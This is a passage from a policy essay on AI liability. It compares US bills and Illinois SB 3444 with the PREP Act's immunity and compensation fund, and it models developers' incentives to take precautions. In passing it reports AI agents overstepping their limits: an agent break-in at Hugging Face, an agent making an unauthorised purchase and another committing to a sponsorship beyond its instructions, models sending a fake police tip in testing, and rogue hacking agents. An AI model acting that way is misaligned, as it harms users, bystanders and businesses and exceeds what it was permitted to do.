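The AI LEAD Act would also ease some practical obstacles to suing. Courts could award lawyers' fees, and companies could not use their terms of service to waive customers' rights. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of exactly what went wrong inside the system. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the injured person could recover from the business that deployed the product. In most cases about a product's design, plaintiffs would still have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced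 the danger, which could be hard with a large AI model that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

Compliance with safety regulations would count in a developer's favor but would not decide the case. Under the PREP Act, by contrast, a regulated manufacturer can defeat even a claim of willful misconduct if the government has not taken successful enforcement action.

The bill's findings cite the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. Sen. Josh Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child and asked why the law should treat the two differently, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

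Lummis's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and Durbin's to the Judiciary Committee. The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Illinois SB 3444

The proposal closest to the PREP Act's immunity was Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on February 4, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill would protect developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

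The protection applies only to "critical harm", which the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

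A developer would be immune if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and published a report on its safety assessments when it released the model. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. The bill does not require an outside audit. Developers could also qualify by accepting certain EU safety requirements or agreeing to let a federal agency test their models, if they had a similar safety protocol.

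A company could also comply by following another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. California and New York already have laws on frontier models, so a company that obeyed them might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

Under SB 3444's thresholds, if a model acting on its own seriously injured 90 people because its developer had been careless, all 90 could sue, but if it injured 100, none could, as long as the developer met the bill's conditions. The usual reason for treating catastrophes separately is that the damages could exceed what any company can pay. The bill would remove the victims' claims rather than reduce them to an affordable amount or find another source of money for them.

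*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported the companies' positions on the bill. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and it hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans and make developers liable when their models seriously harm children.

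Two law professors also criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior told Munis that the law typically doesn't consider a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low" for developers. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting weak requirements. Weil's opposition was predictable, since he has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, but the text of SB 3444 supports his description. The PREP Act is more protective than SB 3444 in one respect, because it bars claims for recklessness as well as negligence.

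On May 22, 2026, the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, according to the legislature's *SB3444* (2026) page. The Senate sends bills there when they miss a deadline. Illinois enacted a different law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, at a signing ceremony covered by the Daily Herald. The law requires annual outside audits and relies on state officials for enforcement, with no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Injured people therefore get no new claim under the law, but it is not an immunity because it does not by itself take away claims they already have.

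### Bessent and the "liability shield"

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to current and former AI researchers' warnings about human extinction. He told CNBC that the labs had announced a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked the government for "a liability shield". He said the administration would not give them one (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

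That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow down and suggesting that the US government help coordinate binding safety standards worldwide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would be "insane" not to change how companies work and have governments put guardrails around the technology. In Pringle's account, neither man asked to be exempt from paying for harm.

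Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the chatbot subscribers who brought the lawsuit argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. A waiver could protect companies from such claims, but it would not affect suits by people injured by AI systems.

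Bessent's criticism would have been fairer if aimed at OpenAI's support for SB 3444 five months earlier. That bill, which Anthropic had opposed, would have created a liability shield, though a state rather than a federal one. In October, Anthropic presented its own draft bill on AI safety and security to US lawmakers (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

### Liability as the administration's safety policy

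By October the administration was presenting liability as an alternative to regulation. Bessent had told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agreed with Bessent that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

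On October 9 the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force did not say what would happen to companies that failed to comply, but its warning presumably referred to government action, since private lawsuits don't depend on a task force.

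Existing law may not cover the cases that worry people most. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. It is also unclear how courts would divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the business using it. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that "no one could be liable" for it under current law. If he is right, refusing to give developers immunity will not be enough to make them pay, because an injured person can still lose if no rule makes the company responsible.

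Two proposals that autumn were meant to close this gap. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc reported that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities. Senators who supported this kind of liability argued that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

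On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This could matter a great deal to injured third parties, who would otherwise have to find out how a company had trained and tested its model to prove it was careless.

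In November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article by the software company Emergent. Officials reportedly feared that the threat of penalties discouraged companies from sharing information. This account needs confirmation because Emergent is not a news organization and its article gives inconsistent dates for the meeting.

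If the report is accurate, the advice covers penalties from government agencies but not private lawsuits. That is almost the reverse of the PREP Act, which bars most private suits but leaves regulators and prosecutors free to act. A company that reported an incident might avoid a fine and still be sued by the people it harmed, possibly with its own report as evidence.

### The proposals beside the PREP Act

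Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 mentions the PREP Act, so the table compares only the proposals' terms, not their sponsors' intentions.

| Proposal | Immunity from private lawsuits | Compensation for injured people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREP Act | Nearly all claims over covered products, except willful misconduct | Claims to the CICP | In force |
| Ball's plan (2025) | Certified developers, for misuse by others, unless reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent | No fund in the outline | Academic proposal |
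| SB 813, California (March 2025 version) | Harms from certified AI | No fund mentioned | Protection weakened by May 2025; rewritten bill passed the legislature in August 2026 |
| RISE Act (June 2025) | Developers that disclose, for errors in professional use, unless reckless or worse | No fund; clients can still sue the professional | Introduced; not passed by its planned start date |
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | None; creates a federal right to sue | Damages and lawyers' fees | Introduced |
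| SB 3444, Illinois (February 2026) | Frontier developers that publish safety documents, for catastrophes, unless intentional or reckless | No fund | Returned to the Assignments Committee in May 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (autumn 2026) | None; adds liability for hacking by AI agents | Damages | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act (October 2026) | None; liability even with reasonable care | Damages | Discussion draft |
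| Task force advice (November 2026) | None; limits regulatory penalties only | No fund; private suits unaffected | Reported, but unconfirmed |

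## Whether the same design would work for harms caused by AI

A compensation fund would give injured people something in return for losing the right to sue, which most of the AI bills don't do. Several scholars have proposed one, but they modeled theirs on other programs, not the PREP Act. The PREP Act covers emergency medical products, and most AI systems differ from these in who wants them released, who checks them beforehand, whom they hurt and how, and who should pay.

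### Emergency vaccines and ordinary AI products

The PREP Act makes most sense when the government needs a product quickly and companies hesitate to supply it. AI developers are already releasing models as fast as they can because they hope to profit, so the public would gain little by offering them immunity to do it. But a government might one day need a model in an emergency, for example if hackers were attacking hospitals across the country and officials asked a developer to deploy an unfinished model to repair the hospitals' software. Some immunity would be reasonable then, because the developer would be taking a risk at the public's request and mainly for the public's benefit.

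Tran (2026) came to a similar view in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* after comparing international vaccine compensation schemes with nuclear liability law. Tran found that few scholars want the state to pay all the compensation for AI harms unless it is deeply involved in the risky activity, for example as a partner in development. Victims would particularly need a fund in such cases, because governments are often immune from suit. Weil (2024) noted in *The Limits of Liability* that officials respond more to political than to financial pressure, so lawsuits would also do little to make them careful.

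Most AI has no equivalent of the FDA's checks on countermeasures. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan calls the regulation American developers face before release "anemic." The same immunity would therefore leave much less deterrence for AI than for countermeasures. Private audits might fill some of the gap. But Haykel (2025) warned in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that auditors who need developers' business may compete by being lenient, and that new capabilities can make an audit obsolete within weeks.

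A vaccine dose has a known maker, date and recipient, but it is often harder to establish which AI system did what, and for whom. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, described a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would have courts use the log of such an exchange to find where the agent exceeded its instructions. That could work well for a customer with an account, but a bystander may never see the log. If a hacker used a freely downloadable model, the victim may not be able to tell which model it was. The CICP's deadline would also be a problem, because it runs from the date of use, which someone who never used the product might not know.

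Some AI cases involve bodily injury, including lawsuits over suicides after conversations with chatbots. Many other failures only cost people money. None of the five incidents in Haykel's report involved a reported physical injury, although a child could have been hurt when Amazon's Alexa suggested touching a penny to the exposed prongs of a plug. In another incident, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

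Under the CICP's rules, Hugging Face would get nothing for the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, because it is a company and suffered no bodily injury. It would also lose the right to sue for negligence, since the PREP Act's immunity extends to property damage and business interruption. That right matters here because negligence law covers a model that escapes from its developer's internal testing. Product liability law doesn't cover such a model, as Ramakrishnan points out, because it applies only to products that a company sells or distributes.

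Public funding is also harder to justify for AI harms. Vaccination can protect people other than the recipient, which is a good reason for taxpayers to help those it injures. Tran doubts that AI is a public good in the same sense, and worries that state-backed compensation would let companies keep the profits while the public bears the losses. Ramakrishnan's partial counterargument is that useful models create benefits their developers can't charge for, as when one helps a doctor diagnose a disease. This might justify subsidizing particular uses. Ramakrishnan also sees a case for a government compensation scheme if AI causes mass unemployment, but doubts that it should be limited to injuries caused by AI.

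The PREP Act's design fits worst when ordinary commercial AI harms a bystander. A vaccine recipient gets some protection from a disease and can usually refuse the dose, whereas someone whose identity is stolen by a stranger's AI agent had no choice and got no benefit. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argued that unhappy customers can move to a competitor, but bystanders have no such leverage over a developer. If bystanders can't sue either, the developer has little financial reason to protect them.

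### What a fund could do better than a court

A no-fault fund would make some claims easier to prove. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the AI system caused the harm and that the developer's carelessness was responsible. The second part can be very difficult, because even if a developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff must show that the test would have prevented the injury. Claimants to a no-fault fund would not have to prove this. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because courts have often relaxed the rules on causation when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, as they did in asbestos cases. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be similarly flexible about AI.

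The fund would still have to decide whether an AI system caused the harm. Haykel writes that a no-fault scheme need only verify that harm occurred and falls within a covered category, which seems too optimistic given how many CICP claims have failed on the medical evidence. For example, if a teenager with a history of mental illness dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, an agency would find it as hard as a jury to determine what the chatbot contributed.

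Funds have a clearer advantage when losses are small or blame is shared. Few people would sue over a $31 purchase of eggs. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a negligence plaintiff who was even 1% at fault can recover nothing, and a developer could argue that the user was careless to give an agent access to a bank account. A fund could pay without dividing the blame. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot program for AI financial agents that covers unauthorized transactions above a minimum amount. This is sensible, because bank records would usually show how much the customer lost and when.

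At the other extreme, victims of a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer might depend on pooled or public money, because winning a lawsuit would get them little.

The last argument for limiting lawsuits is that they could hold back useful products. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), like Ball, doubted judges' expertise, and it argued that differing state laws would burden small companies most. Weil replied that if AI is as promising as its supporters think, companies will have strong reasons to invest even if they must pay for the harm they cause. His reply is persuasive for the industry as a whole, but less so for individual features. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine might make its model refuse such questions, even if the rest of its business was profitable. This risk supports protecting particular uses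 or requiring proof of fault, both of which are much narrower than a general immunity.

Scholars proposed AI funds well before the current debate. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), first circulated in 2019, proposed a fund modeled on the schemes that protect bank deposits. AI companies would pay in advance, with riskier companies paying more, and the paper leaned toward making membership compulsory. It drew on an earlier plan by the scholar Pearl for a fund for victims of driverless-car crashes, paid for by a tax on sales of the cars. Under both plans, injured people would give up the right to sue only if they accepted an award, whereas the PREP Act takes that right away whether or not the fund pays. Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought losses large enough to exhaust their fund were highly unlikely. That part of the plan is dated, because catastrophic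 losses are now one of the main reasons people give for having a fund.

### What the public could lose

Nobody yet has the data to run such a fund well. To set a fair levy, its managers would need to know how often AI systems cause harm and how much each kind of harm costs. These figures are harder to get for AI than for vaccines, where programs can count doses and study injury rates, because AI systems do many different jobs and change every few months. Haykel suggests a federal incident reporting program to collect them. If membership in the fund were voluntary, the safest developers might also leave to avoid paying for the others.

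Immunity would also deprive the public of information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could release a model before Google did. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly. A lawsuit can establish who is right, but the administrators of a fund that pays without regard to fault would have no reason to investigate.

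Liability can also suppress information, because a developer that studies its model's dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs may later use against it. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits to govern AI. Immunity might make companies more willing to look for problems, but it would also remove one of their reasons for fixing them. Ramakrishnan recommends a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent experts or officials checking the work, and this is probably the better remedy.

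### A $2 million precaution

The remaining problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution is worth buying for society because it would reduce the expected loss from $20 million a year to $10 million, but whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the loss the developer would bear.

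| Who pays for the accident | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in full | $10 million | Yes |
| Taxpayers or the victims, because the developer is immune | Nothing | No |
| Ten equal firms, through a shared levy | $1 million | No |
| The developer, up to a cap of $150 million | $1.5 million | No |
| The developer, up to a cap of $300 million | $3 million | Yes |

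A precaution that costs $2 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point pays for itself only if the developer would lose more than $200 million in an accident. Companies also worry about their reputations and about regulators, so a developer with immunity would not ignore safety completely, but it would have less reason to spend money on it.

The levy gives each firm too little reason to take precautions, even though the industry pays for everything. If all ten firms bought the precaution, each would spend $2 million and save $10 million on its levy. But each firm would do even better by leaving the spending to the other nine. The fund could solve this by charging careful firms less, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi wanted, but it would have to know how much each precaution reduces the risk.

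Lawsuits alone also fall short, because a firm with few assets acts as if its liability were capped. A start-up worth $150 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it at most $1.5 million, and it skips the precaution. The result could be different if developers were liable only for negligence, which Ramakrishnan prefers partly for this reason. If a court would treat skipping the precaution as careless, the start-up expects to lose $3 million a year (2% of $150 million) without it and nothing with it, so it buys the precaution. This depends on courts judging carelessness accurately, and Ramakrishnan doesn't think any liability rule gives developers enough reason to prevent losses that would bankrupt them. A developer already facing ruin might take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive.

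### Designs that keep some liability

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because a single accident could ruin them. According to Tran, reactor operators first had to buy private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed additional coverage above it. Congress later replaced most of the government's coverage with a pool. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to an overall cap on liability. Victims of a serious accident can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

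*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for AI catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, so victims can collect more than they could under unlimited liability if the cap is well above the developer's assets and insurance backs it. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers, as nuclear insurers inspect reactors.

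In the worked example, suppose the developer's own insurance covers the first $300 million and ten firms share the other $700 million. If its insurer lowers the premium to match the lower risk, the developer saves $3 million on the premium and $700,000 on its share of the pool, so it buys the precaution. If its own insurance covered only the first $100 million, it would save $1.9 million in total and would not buy the precaution. The result therefore depends on how much the developer's own insurance covers, and on the insurer's ability to judge AI precautions, which is unproven. It is also less clear whom to hold liable for AI harms than for a reactor accident. A reactor has one operator, usually a large company, but Tran notes that the business deploying an AI system may be a small start-up that could not bear the risk.

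Requiring AI developers to buy insurance would achieve little if they were immune from liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that a company has no reason to insure against claims nobody can bring. Even if the law made it buy a policy, the premium would not reflect how dangerous its AI was.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund uses industry money to pay victims when the company responsible can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from that company. An AI fund on this model could pay a business like Hugging Face promptly, if its rules covered business losses, and then pursue the developer, which would give the fund a reason to find out what went wrong. If the fund could recover the full $1 billion in the worked example, the precaution would save the developer $10 million, so the developer would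 buy it, just as if the victims had sued. If the developer expected the fund to recover less than $200 million, it would not buy the precaution. The fund can't collect money that a developer doesn't have, so this design protects the victims of a poor company but doesn't make the company more careful, unless the company must also carry insurance.

A third possibility, also in Haykel's report, is to give developers immunity only against their customers and other parties to their contracts, so bystanders could still sue. This follows Weil and Arnold's distinction: companies that deal with each other can agree in advance on who will pay for an accident, but they can't make such an agreement with a stranger. Hugging Face would probably keep its claim, because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In the worked example, the developer buys the precaution if more than $200 million of the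 harm would fall on bystanders. If all the victims were customers, the precaution would save the developer nothing, although a large business customer might insist on it before signing. Ordinary consumers could not, because they accept standard terms without negotiating.

Haykel also suggests giving immunity only to developers that accept outside audits and pay into a fund. Victims could then apply to the fund for compensation. But if the ten firms in the example paid equal levies, each would still skip the $2 million precaution unless the auditors required it.
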